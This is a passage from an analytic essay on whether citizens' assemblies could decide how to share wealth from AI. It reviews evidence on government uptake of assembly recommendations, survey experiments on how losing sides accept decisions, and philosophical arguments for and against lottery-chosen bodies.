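| Governing politicians and officials both fully support the proposal | 46% | 17% |
| The proposal challenges existing policy | 26% | 42% |
| It comes from a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |

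Expensive proposals were about 20 percentage points more likely to be rejected than cheap ones, and money from outside the council reduced the risk of rejection by 15 points. Proposals were also less likely to be rejected when the council had paid for facilitators, outside consultants and good information. The town's size, wealth and experience with public participation made no clear difference.

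Font and colleagues conclude that councils cherry-pick proposals, implementing the ones that are cheap and the ones they already like. They add that many of the successful proposals would probably have happened anyway. They may overstate the link between political support and implementation, though, because the interviews took place years later. By then, an official whose council had built a footpath might well remember having favoured it, even if they hadn't.

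None of this is direct evidence about citizens' assemblies, since the study did not examine whether participants were chosen by lottery. Most of the proposals were also small. One plan included a business incubator and a walking trail from a castle, both much smaller undertakings than taking shares in OpenAI.

The evidence on national assemblies supports the same conclusion but is much less precise. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the French government favoured proposals that offered incentives over those that imposed rules, and that it responded more to detailed proposals. Ecologic Institute (2021), comparing France, Ireland and the United Kingdom, also emphasised concrete recommendations, enough time to write them, and political backing from the start. But detail may not be the cause, because lawyers and technical advisers helped the French members write their most detailed proposals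 and may have steered them towards things a ministry could accept.

The UK-based Centre for Climate Change and Social Transformations (CAST) reviewed 25 publications on national climate assemblies. Its summary, *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), reports that few of these assemblies have clearly affected policy. It suggests that policymaking often has no stage at which officials must consider the recommendations, and that sponsors influence the result through the questions they ask and how they respond. It also notes that every assembly is different and that effects can take years to appear, which explains why effects are hard to detect but not why governments fail to act. The review is compatible with the finding that France adopted 71% of its convention's proposals at least in part, because adoption alone doesn't show that the convention caused the change.

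An official commitment seems to help if the government can keep it. Participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend a fixed sum, did best in Spain, and Font and colleagues think this is partly because the council has already set the money aside. Macron's promise was far broader, and he couldn't keep it because a president can't oblige parliament to pass 149 proposals unchanged. It also gave nobody a way to demand an explanation. In May 2021 the MP Paula Forteza submitted a formal question about the broken promise on behalf of a member of the public. She renewed it in January 2022, and it lapsed when her term ended that June (parliamentary record of Forteza 2021, *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*). The Irish resolution of 2016 promised only what a government could deliver, which was a response to each recommendation and a timetable for any referendum.

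These findings suggest that governments would be more likely to adopt recommendations from an assembly dividing the payout of an existing AI fund than from one proposing a new levy. Dividing a payout is similar to participatory budgeting, while a new levy would challenge current policy and probably split the government.

### Putting the recommendations to a referendum

Some governments put an assembly's proposal to a referendum, so it can pass even if ministers are reluctant to support it. Politicians still decide whether to hold the vote, how the question is worded and how large a majority the proposal needs.

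| Referendum | Voted yes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland 2015, same-sex marriage | 62% | Passed |
| Ireland 2015, lower minimum age for presidents | 27% | Failed |
| Ireland 2018, ending the constitutional ban on abortion | 66% | Passed |
| Ireland 2024, definition of the family | 32% | Failed |
| Ireland 2024, care | 26% | Failed |
| British Columbia 2005, new voting system | 57.7% | Failed (needed 60%) |
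| Ontario 2007, new voting system | 37% | Failed (needed 60%) |
| British Columbia 2009, same system as in 2005 | 39% | Failed (needed 60%) |

The body behind the marriage referendum consisted of 66 citizens chosen by lottery, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2013, 79% of its members voted for same-sex marriage. Members only narrowly supported a lower minimum age for presidential candidates, which voters heavily rejected on the same day that they approved same-sex marriage. Most of the body's other proposals for changing the constitution, including lowering the voting age to 16, never reached voters, so the referendums included only proposals that politicians were willing to risk putting to a public vote.

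Ireland convened an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider abortion. In 2017, 64% of its members backed making abortion legal for any reason. A parliamentary committee then reviewed the recommendations and settled on a limit of 12 weeks. The government published an outline of the law before the referendum, so voters knew roughly what would follow if they changed the constitution. The new law took effect in January 2019, less than two years after the assembly voted.

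The 2024 referendums also began with an assembly, but the government changed the assembly's wording. Ireland's constitution says the state shall try to ensure that mothers don't have to take paid work "to the neglect of their duties in the home". The assembly on gender equality wanted to replace this with an obligation on the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The government's version said only that the state would "strive" to support care that family members give one another. Some carers and disabled people campaigned against it because they thought it left the work to families and promised them nothing. The assembly had also asked the state to protect families beyond those based on marriage, and the government wrote "durable relationships", a phrase ministers struggled to define.

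Nobody tested whether voters would have approved the original wording. Some people voted no because they liked the existing text, and others because they found the proposals confusing. But the episode does show that an assembly's support doesn't transfer to a text its members never approved. It is also relevant to AI gains because the government removed the part most likely to cost it money. If an assembly recommended that every resident "shall receive" an equal share of a fund's payout, a government could put "the state shall strive to share the benefits of AI" to the voters instead.

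In British Columbia, the government did not change the assembly's proposal but had already set a threshold of 60% of the vote for it to pass. The new voting system won a majority in 77 of the province's 79 electoral districts but narrowly missed that threshold. On the same day, the governing party won re-election with 46% of the vote. A 60% threshold may be sensible for a change that is hard to reverse, but the politicians who chose it had won their seats under the old system. Support had fallen sharply by the second vote in 2009. A campaign for an AI dividend that narrowly missed a similar threshold might also lose support before it got a second vote.

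### France's convention on the end of life

France has held two more national conventions since the one on climate, and neither was asked to draft laws. The latest, on how to organise children's days, brought together 133 people for seven sessions in 2025, according to *La Convention citoyenne sur les temps de l'enfant*, a page from CESE, the state advisory council that hosts the conventions.

In the assembly in between, which ran from December 2022 to April 2023, 184 members considered whether French law on end-of-life care needed to change. About three-quarters voted to allow some form of assisted dying. The members also wanted better palliative care. Macron promised a bill and his government introduced one in April 2024, but that June he dissolved the National Assembly before it could hold its first vote on the text. The deputies elected afterwards split the subject into two bills. In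 May 2025 they approved the one on palliative care unanimously and the one on assisted dying by 305 votes to 199. Both then went to the Senate, where the right had a majority.

This process took longer than Ireland's, even though the president supported the main recommendation. The convention gave him a reason to act and probably made the subject safer for him, but it couldn't protect the bill from an election. A plan to distribute AI gains would face the same risk, particularly in the United States, where control of Congress can change every two years.

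### Permanent assemblies

A temporary assembly disbands just as the government starts deciding what to do, so members who want to check on progress have to do it in their own time. Some of the French members set up an association to do this. A permanent body can keep asking the government about progress. *From Projects to Permanence* (MacDonald-Nelson, Terry and colleagues, DemocracyNext, 2026) counts more than 1,000 assemblies worldwide but only around 25 that are institutionalised, which usually means that a law or regulation protects their future.

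The best-known permanent system of citizens' assemblies is in German-speaking Belgium, which has about 80,000 people. Assemblies of 25 to 50 people write recommendations, and a separate permanent council of 24 citizens monitors what happens to them. Members of parliament and the responsible minister have to discuss the recommendations with the citizens in public. They can refuse any of them but must give reasons. About a year later, they meet the citizens again to review progress.

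Paris has gone further by letting its assembly of 100 residents, which began in 2021, draft bills with the city. The city council adopted the first, on homelessness, in July 2024. The assembly also chooses the theme of the city's participatory budget, so it has some influence over spending.

There isn't yet good evidence that governments adopt more of an assembly's recommendations when it is permanent. A council that creates a permanent assembly probably already likes listening to citizens, and it might have adopted the same proposals from a temporary one. The politicians who set up these assemblies can also usually repeal the rules that protect them. Neither assembly has had to propose anything as contentious as a national tax on a powerful industry.

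### Do taxes and transfers fare worse?

Redistributive proposals take money from one group and give it to another, so the group that pays always has a reason to oppose them. No study has yet established whether governments reject them more often than other assembly recommendations. Font and colleagues recorded what a proposal would cost the council but not who would pay, and a tax on the richest residents might cost the council almost nothing. The French counts don't list redistributive proposals separately either.

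The fates of individual tax proposals give some idea:

| Proposal | Support among members | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| France: 4% tax on company dividends | Majority | President rejected it |
| France: new wealth tax | Over 70% | Macron's government did not adopt it |
| France: tax on heavy cars | Majority | Adopted with a higher weight threshold |
| UK: tax that rises as people fly more | 80% | Not adopted; government halved the tax on domestic flights in 2023 |
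| Ireland: higher carbon tax | 80% | Adopted, rising to €100 a tonne by 2030 |
| Ireland: tax on farm emissions | 89% | Not adopted |
| Melbourne: higher property tax | Panel recommendation | State capped increases |
| South Korea: higher pension contributions | 56% | Adopted in full |

Ireland offers the most useful comparison, because the same assembly proposed both a carbon tax and a tax on farm emissions in 2017. The farm tax had more support among members, but only the carbon tax went ahead. Ireland already had a carbon tax, and almost everyone pays it in small amounts. The farm tax would have been new and would have fallen on a well-organised industry. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. The French dividend tax also fits this theory. Macron said the tax would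 damage France's competitiveness.

But eight hand-picked cases can't settle the question. They come from five countries, the proposals differ in many other ways, and Melbourne's property tax hit a limit even though most households would have shared the cost. A proper test would use every recommendation from many assemblies and compare the redistributive ones with others that had similar costs and similar support within the government. Until somebody does this, we can say only that a levy on AI companies resembles the proposals that failed more than those that passed, because it would be new and would fall on a few very rich companies that can afford to fight it.

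A government can also adopt only half of a redistributive plan. Suppose an assembly recommends a levy that raises $100 billion and payments that cost $100 billion. If the government introduces only the payments, uptake is 50%, but the public is borrowing the money and the companies are paying nothing. South Korea's parliament did the reverse when it adopted the higher pension contributions but left out most of the pension increase. An assembly could guard against this by recommending that the payments begin only once the levy is in force and never exceed what it raises. The government could still refuse, but would find it harder to present half the plan as the assembly's choice.

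## Whether people outside the assembly accept its decisions

If 100 people decided how to share AI wealth in the United States, about 342 million others would have to live with the decision. Some would get less than they wanted, and the owners of AI companies could lose a great deal. Politicians could more easily keep the scheme going if the people who lost by it still thought the decision was fair. Whether they would think so is a question of perceived legitimacy, which researchers can test.

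### How researchers test acceptance

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers ask people what they think of a policy, then have each person read a short, randomly assigned story about how the decision on it was made. In one version parliament decides, and in another a group of citizens chosen by lottery has a say. Participants then rate how fair the process was and how willing they are to accept the decision. Because only the story differs between groups, a clear difference in their average ratings is the effect of the process.

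Researchers can also separate winners from losers by comparing the decision in the story with what each person wanted. Losers' reactions are the harder test of whether people accept a process, because winners tend to think well of any process that gives them what they want. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a result "losers' consent."

In a conjoint experiment reported in *Catching the ‘Deliberative Wave’?*, Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022) showed 2,039 people in Germany six pairs of imaginary citizen forums and asked which forum in each pair they preferred. The experiment varied nine features of the forums at once and at random, including how they chose their members, how large they were, whether their decisions were binding and what they decided. The average effect of a feature is the difference between how often people chose forums with it and how often they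 chose forums without it.

Participants in these survey experiments don't gain or lose any money, so they can call a decision acceptable without bearing its consequences. The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing processes than for predicting how people would react to a real levy.

### Advice is more popular than power

In spring 2020, researchers asked people in 15 Western European countries what they thought of having citizens chosen by lottery decide policy "instead of politicians". On a scale from 0 (a very bad idea) to 10 (a very good one), the average answer from 14,043 people was 4.3. About 18% answered 0, and 6% answered 10.

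This looks very different from the favourable results of the Pew and Sciences Po surveys, but Pew's respondents could support an assembly without taking any power from parliament. The phrase "instead of politicians" probably matters too, because majorities in the Sciences Po survey were willing to make assemblies' recommendations binding.

The German respondents preferred forums that advised officials or sent their proposals to a referendum over forums that made binding decisions. They also preferred a lottery to self-selection, large groups to small ones, clear majorities to narrow ones, and a mixture of citizens and politicians to citizens alone. People dissatisfied with politics were less opposed to binding decisions, but they were mostly indifferent. Respondents were 6.5 percentage points more likely to choose a forum if it reached the conclusion they wanted. This and the size of the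 group were the most important of the nine features.

The survey of 15 countries also suggests that people judge assemblies partly by whether they expect to win. The researchers told a random half of the respondents how many of their compatriots shared their views on European integration, immigration and social benefits. Support for letting an assembly decide was higher among people who learned that most others agreed with them. On social benefits, people in the majority were more supportive even without being given the figures, presumably because they could guess. Many of the Americans who want AI companies to transfer half their stock to the public might therefore welcome an assembly on the subject, but they might stop supporting it if it voted for a transfer of only 5%.

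One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels "helping set AI rules", with similar support among Trump voters, Biden voters and swing voters. One Project campaigns for assemblies with binding authority over AI, and it does not give the poll's full question, sample size or date, or say who paid for it. Even if the figure is accurate, someone who wants a panel to help write safety rules may not want it to decide who gets a dividend.

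In a more useful poll, pollsters would ask half the respondents about a panel that advises Congress on AI wealth and the other half about a panel whose vote is final. They would then ask everyone whether they would still support the panel if it decided against them.

### How losers judge a decision about money

The experiment closest to an AI dividend took place in Ireland. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, told 1,309 adults about a plan for a universal basic income of €200 a week for each adult and €30 for each child. The scheme would replace most other benefits, and higher taxes would pay for it. Each person said whether Ireland should introduce it, and then read a story in which the final decision went against their answer.

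The researchers varied whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision, and whether a citizens' assembly made a recommendation first. These are the average ratings out of 10 that their statistical model implies:

| Who decided | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament alone | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament, overruling an assembly | 5.0 | 5.6 |
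| Parliament, following an assembly | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum alone | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum, overruling an assembly | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Referendum, following an assembly | 6.9 | 7.1 |

An assembly made people who disliked parliament's decision more willing to accept it, but only if parliament had followed the assembly's recommendation. A referendum had a larger effect, perhaps because everyone can vote in one but very few people get a seat in an assembly. Using both received the highest ratings. This favours having an assembly draft a plan for AI gains and then putting the plan to a referendum, as British Columbia did when it considered changing its voting system.

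The benefits came mainly from people with little trust in politicians. That is encouraging for supporters of assemblies because, in the Collective Intelligence Project's poll on AI wealth, more people distrusted their government than trusted it.

In the Irish stories the assembly never had the last word. It did in three Dutch experiments, which Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, combined with nine Swedish ones for a total of 5,352 people. The Dutch participants watched a short cartoon about a decision in their own municipality. In one version the mayor and councillors decided. In the other, 40 residents chosen by lottery discussed the question, and the municipality did what most of them wanted. The appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?* reports how much this raised people's ratings of fairness, and how much getting the outcome they wanted raised them. On a scale from 0 to 100,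 the effects were:

| Decision | People | Effect of letting the 40 residents decide | Effect of getting the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to open a centre for 150 asylum seekers | 796 | +9 | +13 |
| Whether to spend extra money on police or on help for pupils | 760 | +24 | +4 |
| Whether to cut spending on police or on help for pupils | 915 | +7 | +9 |

When the municipality had extra money, the process mattered six times as much as the outcome, but when it had to make cuts, the outcome mattered slightly more. Some of the contrast may arise because the researchers worded the fairness question differently in the second experiment, but people may also care more about winning when they have something to lose. An assembly dividing the payout of an existing AI fund would resemble the case with extra money, while one deciding how much to take from AI companies would be closer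 to the case with cuts.

In all 12 experiments, losers rated a participatory process as fairer than a decision by representatives. But people can consider a process fair and still reject its decision. The researchers who ran the Swedish experiments looked at acceptance in a larger set of 28, and concluded that getting the preferred outcome affected acceptance much more than any choice of procedure. Some of these experiments had real stakes, with high-school classes receiving about $290 and deciding whether to give it to Doctors Without Borders or keep it for a party.

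One reason for the difference is that a procedure mostly affects acceptance indirectly. It first has to make the decision seem fairer, and the sense of fairness then has to make people more willing to accept the decision. In symbols,

effect on acceptance = (effect on fairness) × (acceptance gained per point of fairness)

In Ireland, perceived fairness rose by 0.96 points and acceptance by 0.58 when an assembly's advice prevailed, or about 0.6 points of acceptance for each point of fairness. Winning makes the process seem fairer and also makes people happier with the decision itself.

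A fair process can therefore make a loss easier to accept, but it usually can't make up for it, and it probably helps less as the loss grows. Someone who wanted a $1,000 cheque and gets $730 because the assembly spent the rest on retraining may accept the result if the process was fair. An investor who loses half of her shares has a much stronger reason to object, and she can hire lawyers to challenge the decision. None of these experiments measured how people react to a loss of that size.

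### When a government ignores the advice

Rejecting an assembly's advice may be worse than never asking for it. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) tested this with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Participants read news stories about how the Flemish government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, a panel of 50 citizens chosen by lottery recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without a panel.

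Compared with when the government decided alone, adopting both measures raised fairness ratings by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to accept the decision by 0.45. Adopting neither lowered fairness ratings by 0.64 points, acceptance by 0.53, and trust in the government by about a quarter of a point.

Adopting only one of the two measures also appeared to do harm, lowering the various ratings by 0.15 to 0.32 points. Governments may consider partial adoption generous, but the public may focus on the proposals they rejected. Van Dijk and Lefevere had made no prediction about partial adoption and treat this result as exploratory, so it is less certain than the others. It still matters because partial adoption is common. They cite an OECD count of 55 mini-publics in which governments carried out only some of the recommendations in about half of the cases.

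The Irish experiment found no such backlash. Overruling the assembly cancelled most of its benefit, but losers were no less satisfied than if there had been no assembly. The results may differ because the Flemish government rejected advice from a panel it had set up itself, whereas in Ireland parliament or the voters had the final say. Irish respondents may also have been used to seeing assemblies' proposals fail. Neither experiment tested whether giving reasons for the rejection would have helped, although the system in German-speaking Belgium relies on this by making politicians explain each refusal.

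Among Flemish respondents who got the transport measures they liked least, a panel whose advice the government fully adopted still made the process seem fairer, but it did not reliably make them more willing to accept the decision. The sample overrepresented men, older people and graduates, so the effect could differ in the whole population.

### Making a loss easier to accept

Learning why other people disagreed may help people accept a decision that goes against them. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 181 Americans voted online on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Before learning the outcome, a random half of them explored a chart of other people's likely positions, with recordings in which those people described their own lives. In one, a nurse talked about staff shortages. All the participants were then told that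 the decision had gone against them, whatever they had chosen.

People who saw the chart trusted the process more, by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 76th. They were also more willing to accept the decision, by 0.34 standard deviations, though the evidence is weaker. They did not change their minds about the policies, so the chart seems to have helped people accept a decision they still thought was wrong.

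The recordings may not explain the whole effect. To make the result believable, the researchers selected the people on the chart so that most of them appeared to disagree with the participant. Participants who saw the chart therefore had evidence that they were in the minority. The others received only the result, and some of them suspected that the vote was rigged. An experiment that gave everyone the vote totals, but only half of them the recordings, would show how much the stories added.

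Some participants had also given a 45-minute interview to an AI system about their lives and opinions, which made them feel more heard. But the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had done the interview, compared with 0.71 among those who had not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process were more disappointed when they lost. One participant who had done the interview but not seen the chart said, "When it went my way... they must have listened." A national consultation on AI wealth that collected millions of such interviews before an assembly met could leave many people disappointed.

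Leaders on the losing side can also help losers accept a decision. In an experiment reported in the online appendix *S.I. 3 Effects on losers*, losers rated a decision as 0.93 points less fair than winners did, and a message from a politician gracefully accepting defeat raised losers' ratings by about as much. Another experiment, in *S.I. 10 Effects on losers*, found a smaller effect of about 0.3 points among 1,394 losers. The size of the winning majority made no difference to them. So although the German respondents preferred forums with clear majorities, a large majority may do little to reconcile losers to the decision.

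An assembly on AI gains could ask members who were outvoted to say publicly why they lost and whether they accept the result. Shelly Kuhl, who lost the argument over council pay in the Lexington assembly but stayed enthusiastic, would have been a good choice. But members should be free to call the process unfair, since a scripted concession would be worthless.

*Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* points out that a fair chance of winning next time also makes losing easier to bear. A panel that divided an AI fund's payout every year would give losers that chance, at least in principle. But if members voted for their own interests, a small group such as students could lose every year. A one-time tax that took half of a company's shares would give the company's owners no second chance unless a later government returned the shares.

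### How the result reaches everyone else

In the experiments on citizens' panels, researchers told participants about the panel, whereas a real assembly has to attract the public's attention. Even in Ireland, where assemblies have dealt with abortion and same-sex marriage, only about two-thirds of voters had heard of the 2016–18 assembly, and only about half could correctly identify features such as random selection, according to a survey cited by Germann and colleagues.

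Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review began in 2010. In each review, a panel of 20 to 24 voters chosen by stratified lottery spent about four or five days studying a measure already on the ballot. They questioned campaigners from both sides and independent experts, then wrote a one-page statement of their main findings and the best arguments for and against the measure. The state printed the statement in the official pamphlet it posts to almost every voter before an election. Panel members did not write the measure or decide whether it passed.

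In 2010 an Oregon panel reviewed a measure to lengthen prison sentences for some repeat offenders, and 21 of its 24 members opposed it. In an experiment with voters who had not yet read the voters' pamphlet, about two-thirds of those who did not see the panel's statement supported the measure, compared with about 40% of those who did. The measure still passed with 57% of the vote. Fewer than half of the state's voters had heard of the review by then, but about half had in later elections.

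Reading the statements also helped voters answer factual questions about the measures more accurately. Other surveys linked the reviews to voters' confidence in their own political ability and in the government's responsiveness, but this evidence is less clear because confident voters may be more likely to read a pamphlet. Knobloch and Gastil, in *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes*, combined data from 15 reviews, but they studied how satisfied panel members were and what they learned, not how voters reacted.

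One review dealt with a question similar to the distribution of AI gains. When Oregon collected much more corporate income tax than expected, it used to return the surplus to companies. A 2012 measure proposed giving it to schools instead. The panel supported the measure by 19 votes to 5, and about 60% of voters approved it. This does not show that the panel changed the result, since voters might have chosen schools over companies anyway.

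The Oregon model gives voters information without requiring them to accept the panel's authority. Voters can read the panel's statement and still vote the other way, as many did on prison sentences. The model would suit a referendum on an AI fund, especially if an assembly had written the proposal, because a second panel could check the assembly's work. The statement could show how much a typical household would receive, which services would get less if the cheques were larger, and what the minority thought. Voters might still reject the plan, as Irish voters rejected both changes that followed their country's assembly on gender equality.

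## Whether a randomly chosen body has the right to bind everyone else

People might accept an assembly's decision about AI wealth even if the assembly had no right to make it. Philosophers who study that right have mostly argued about lottocracy, a more ambitious proposal in which citizens chosen by lottery replace elected legislators. An assembly that divided a single fund would have much less power, so some of the arguments about lottocracy apply to it only in part.

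### The case for giving power to a lottery

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero published an influential argument for lottocracy in 2014. It has four steps:

1. Elections make politicians serve the public only if voters can tell what their representatives are doing and whether it is good for them.
2. On most subjects voters can't tell, because policy is complicated and they have little reason to study it.
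3. Politicians can therefore favour the rich and well-organised groups that help pay for their campaigns, and still keep their seats.
4. Citizens chosen by lottery have no campaigns to pay for, so these groups have less hold over them.

Guerrero would set up legislatures of 300 people, each covering one subject, such as health care. Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, a review of his later book, explains that members would learn and deliberate much as a citizens' assembly does, then vote on laws.

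The first three steps apply well to AI wealth. The subject is complicated, and the companies that would pay a levy can afford to influence elections. Leading the Future, a political group funded by AI investors and executives, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. But Boston Review points out that the strength of Guerrero's case depends on which elections he compares lotteries with. Many of his complaints are about the American system of electing one person per district, and a system in which voters choose between party lists might do better.

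The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who joined Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang in proposing global public deliberation on AI in 2026, also argues that lotteries are more equal than elections. Elections, she argues, favour people who are rich, famous or confident, while a lottery gives a cleaner the same chance of governing as a banker. Guerrero's figures from 2014 support her claim about elections. Nearly half the members of Congress were worth more than $1 million, and more than half were lawyers or bankers.

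Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati, two critics of lottocracy, replied in a 2024 book that an equal chance of holding power does not give people equal power. If the United States drew a new assembly of 100 people every year, each of its roughly 270 million adults would have about a 1 in 45,000 chance of serving in 60 years. Those not chosen would have no formal say in the assembly's decisions. A raffle for the whole of a $350 billion payout would also give everyone an equal chance, but it would not distribute the money equally. In *Against Lottocracy*, Umbers also objects that lotteries create social and political inequalities of their own.

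Very few voters ever sit in Congress either, as Landemore could reply, but they can all vote on who does. Her argument is therefore stronger for an assembly that works alongside an elected parliament, because then nobody has to give up a vote.

Landemore also argues that groups whose members think in different ways tend to make better decisions. Part of the reason is mathematical. When people estimate a number,

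(average guess − truth)² = average of (each guess − truth)² − variance of the guesses

Suppose that a levy would cut investment by 10%, and three assembly members guess 4%, 10% and 22%. Their average guess is 12%, which has a squared error of 4. This equals the average of their individual squared errors (60) minus the variance of their guesses (56). Three experts who all guess 15% are more accurate on average, with squared errors of 25, but averaging their guesses leaves the error at 25 because they all make the same mistake.

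The members do well only because their mistakes partly cancel out. If a misleading briefing persuades all of them that the answer is 20%, the squared error rises to 100. The argument also assumes that the question has a right answer. How much a levy would reduce investment does, but whether students or pensioners deserve more of the money may not. Diversity is therefore a better reason to trust an assembly's judgement about the effects of a levy than to trust its division of the proceeds.

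### Deferring to people nobody chose

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) objects to binding assemblies even if they make good decisions. She argues that because laws force people to comply, citizens owe one another reasons that take the losing side's views seriously. She says people defer "blindly" when they have no reason to expect a body's decisions to match the ones they would make if they thought the issue through. Someone who votes for a party that shares her aims isn't deferring blindly, even if she knows little about policy. But an assembly contains people with a wide range of views, and outsiders can't choose which of them will be in the majority, though they would have to obey its decisions if they were binding.

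Lafont thinks free consent would not solve this, because citizens who authorised a dictator would not be living in a democracy, even if they could later change their minds. It would also not be enough for the assembly to usually be right, because people can't make a decision their own without knowing the reasons for it. People can support universal basic income, one of her examples, for incompatible reasons. The same is true of an AI dividend. If an assembly approved one because AI companies had used the public's work, people outside it might then have to accept payments to authors abroad. If it approved the dividend as compensation for lost jobs, they might have to accept smaller cheques for people still in work.

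The best reply is that if a representative panel votes 65 to 35 for equal cheques, an outsider with no opinion yet has roughly a 65% chance of siding with the majority after studying the question. Lafont denies that outsiders have any more reason to identify with the majority than with the minority. But she also discusses a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people the best chance of getting their way. She agrees that someone who defers to a majority for that reason is not deferring blindly. Similar reasoning seems to apply to a panel if it does match the public.

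The reply that the assembly shares people's aims is weaker when the vote is close, because sampling error could have changed the result, and when the people who volunteer differ from the rest of the public. It also doesn't answer people who already know that they disagree with the majority. For example, an investor who expects to lose half of her shares has good reason to think that the assembly does not share her aims.

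Lafont and Urbinati also stress that elections let people organise behind rival programmes. Laid-off workers who want a larger share of AI wealth can back a party that promises it, but they can't campaign for seats in an assembly chosen by lottery. They could still try to persuade the whole public, including whoever is chosen, but AI companies could do the same with far more money.

### Members whom nobody can vote out

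Other critics are more worried about what members would do with their power. In *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, Landa and Pevnick (2020) argue that voters have little reason to study policy because a single ballot almost never changes an election. Legislators have more reason to learn because their votes matter much more. But power without accountability is dangerous, because people can use it for themselves. Elections give legislators power and let voters remove them, while a lottery gives members power without that accountability.

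Landa and Pevnick accept that elections control politicians poorly, since voters get one vote to judge years of decisions on many subjects. They claim only that well-designed elections set some limit on how badly legislators can behave. The limit may be quite low when trillions of dollars are at stake. A politician who cared only about money would sell a vote if

reward > (added risk of losing the seat × value of the seat) + (chance of conviction × cost of the punishment)

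For an assembly member, the first term on the right is zero. Members of Congress earn $174,000 a year. If selling a vote raised a member's chance of losing another ten years in office by 20 percentage points, the first term would be about $350,000. Even if politicians value their jobs at ten times their salaries, the term would be only $3.5 million, half a millionth of the $7 trillion in shares that the Sanders bill would transfer. With so much at stake, the threat of losing office adds little protection, so the risk of punishment has to deter both politicians and assembly members.

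Another advantage of elections is that voters can replace the people who made a bad decision with others who will reverse it. Voters could reverse an assembly's decisions in the same way if parliament kept the right to repeal them, but the assembly would then no longer have the final say.

Landa and Pevnick also identify two dilemmas in designing a permanent lottery-chosen body. The first is about term length. Members who serve briefly depend on officials who know more than they do, but if they serve for years, lobbyists have time to win them over. The second is about power, since a powerful body is worth capturing and elected politicians can work around a weak one. A panel that divided an AI fund's payout each year would face the first dilemma immediately, because new members would need the fund's managers to explain the accounts.

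Past mini-publics may have behaved well partly because so little depended on them, which seriously weakens them as evidence. Nobody had much reason to bribe the 50 Austrians who gave away €25 million, so their good behaviour does not show how an assembly would cope with pressure from the richest companies in the world.

### A check on elites, or a second chamber

In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Bagg agrees that ordinary citizens should not write laws. Legislation is so broad that they would need years of training, and whoever trained them could steer them. But he thinks lotteries are good at preventing corruption, because no outsider can influence who is chosen, and those chosen have no political careers to protect and don't share the habits of a political class.

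He would therefore use citizens as something like a trial jury for government decisions. The jurors would serve for days or a few weeks and answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether officials had favoured a company at the public's expense. A law would set the standard in advance, and advocates for each side would present the evidence, so the jurors would depend less on organisers.

Such a jury would suit an AI wealth fund. The Sanders bill lets the fund's seven commissioners decide what to do when safety conflicts with the value of the shares, and a jury could judge whether they had ignored a safety problem to protect the share price. Bagg also mentions Gordon Arlen's proposal for citizen tax juries, which would investigate and punish tax avoidance by the very rich. A tax jury could decide whether a company had disguised its AI sales to stay below the bill's $200 million threshold.

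Bagg himself worries most that another body with the power to block decisions might protect the status quo. For AI gains, the jury should therefore be able to review decisions to exempt a company as well as decisions to charge one. His model also leaves the largest question unanswered, because he would not give a jury an open-ended task like "How should we divide $350 billion?"

In *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition*, Abizadeh (2020) would give citizens more power than that. He argues that elections let people act politically and hold representatives to account but are bad for equality and impartiality, while lotteries are good for equality and impartiality but provide no accountability. So he proposes that Canada keep its elected House of Commons and fill its Senate by lottery. Jeliazkov's *Sortition and the Reform of the Canadian Senate*, a student project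 with Abizadeh, describes one version, in which 400 citizens would serve staggered four-year terms.

Under this arrangement, a levy on AI gains would need the approval of both elected politicians and randomly chosen citizens, so an investor who objected to it could vote against politicians who had approved it. But Landa and Pevnick point out that if citizens can only accept or reject bills, the elected chamber need only offer them something slightly better than the status quo. Letting citizens amend bills would help, but the two chambers might then fail to agree, which would leave the money with the companies.

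In *Why Hybrid Bicameralism Is Not Right for Sortition*, Bouricius (2018), a former member of Vermont's House of Representatives, finds structural problems in pairing an elected chamber with one chosen by lot. Bagg suspects that citizens who worked beside professional politicians would end up joining the existing parties. He still prefers the pairing to abolishing elections, because parties at least fight over the agenda in public.

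### Bribes, job offers and what protects juries

High voting thresholds protect minorities, but they also make it much cheaper to buy a veto. Suppose that 85 members of a 100-member assembly support a levy that would cost AI companies trillions. Under simple majority rule, somebody who wanted to stop it would have to bribe 35 of them to switch sides. Under the 80% rule that some practitioners recommend, six would be enough, which would cost $60 million at $10 million each.

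The briber's main problem is that members may report the offer. If each member approached has a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 1 in 64 for six members and about 1 in 34 billion for 35.

Jurors in criminal trials have both refused and accepted bribes. During a Minnesota fraud trial in 2024, a visitor left about $120,000 in cash at a juror's home and promised more if she voted to acquit. She called the police, and the judge removed her from the jury and kept the others away from outsiders until they reached a verdict. But in the 1987 trial of the Mafia boss John Gotti, a juror sold his vote for $60,000, and the jury acquitted Gotti. The juror had made the offer himself, so hiding his name from the defendants would not have prevented the bribe.

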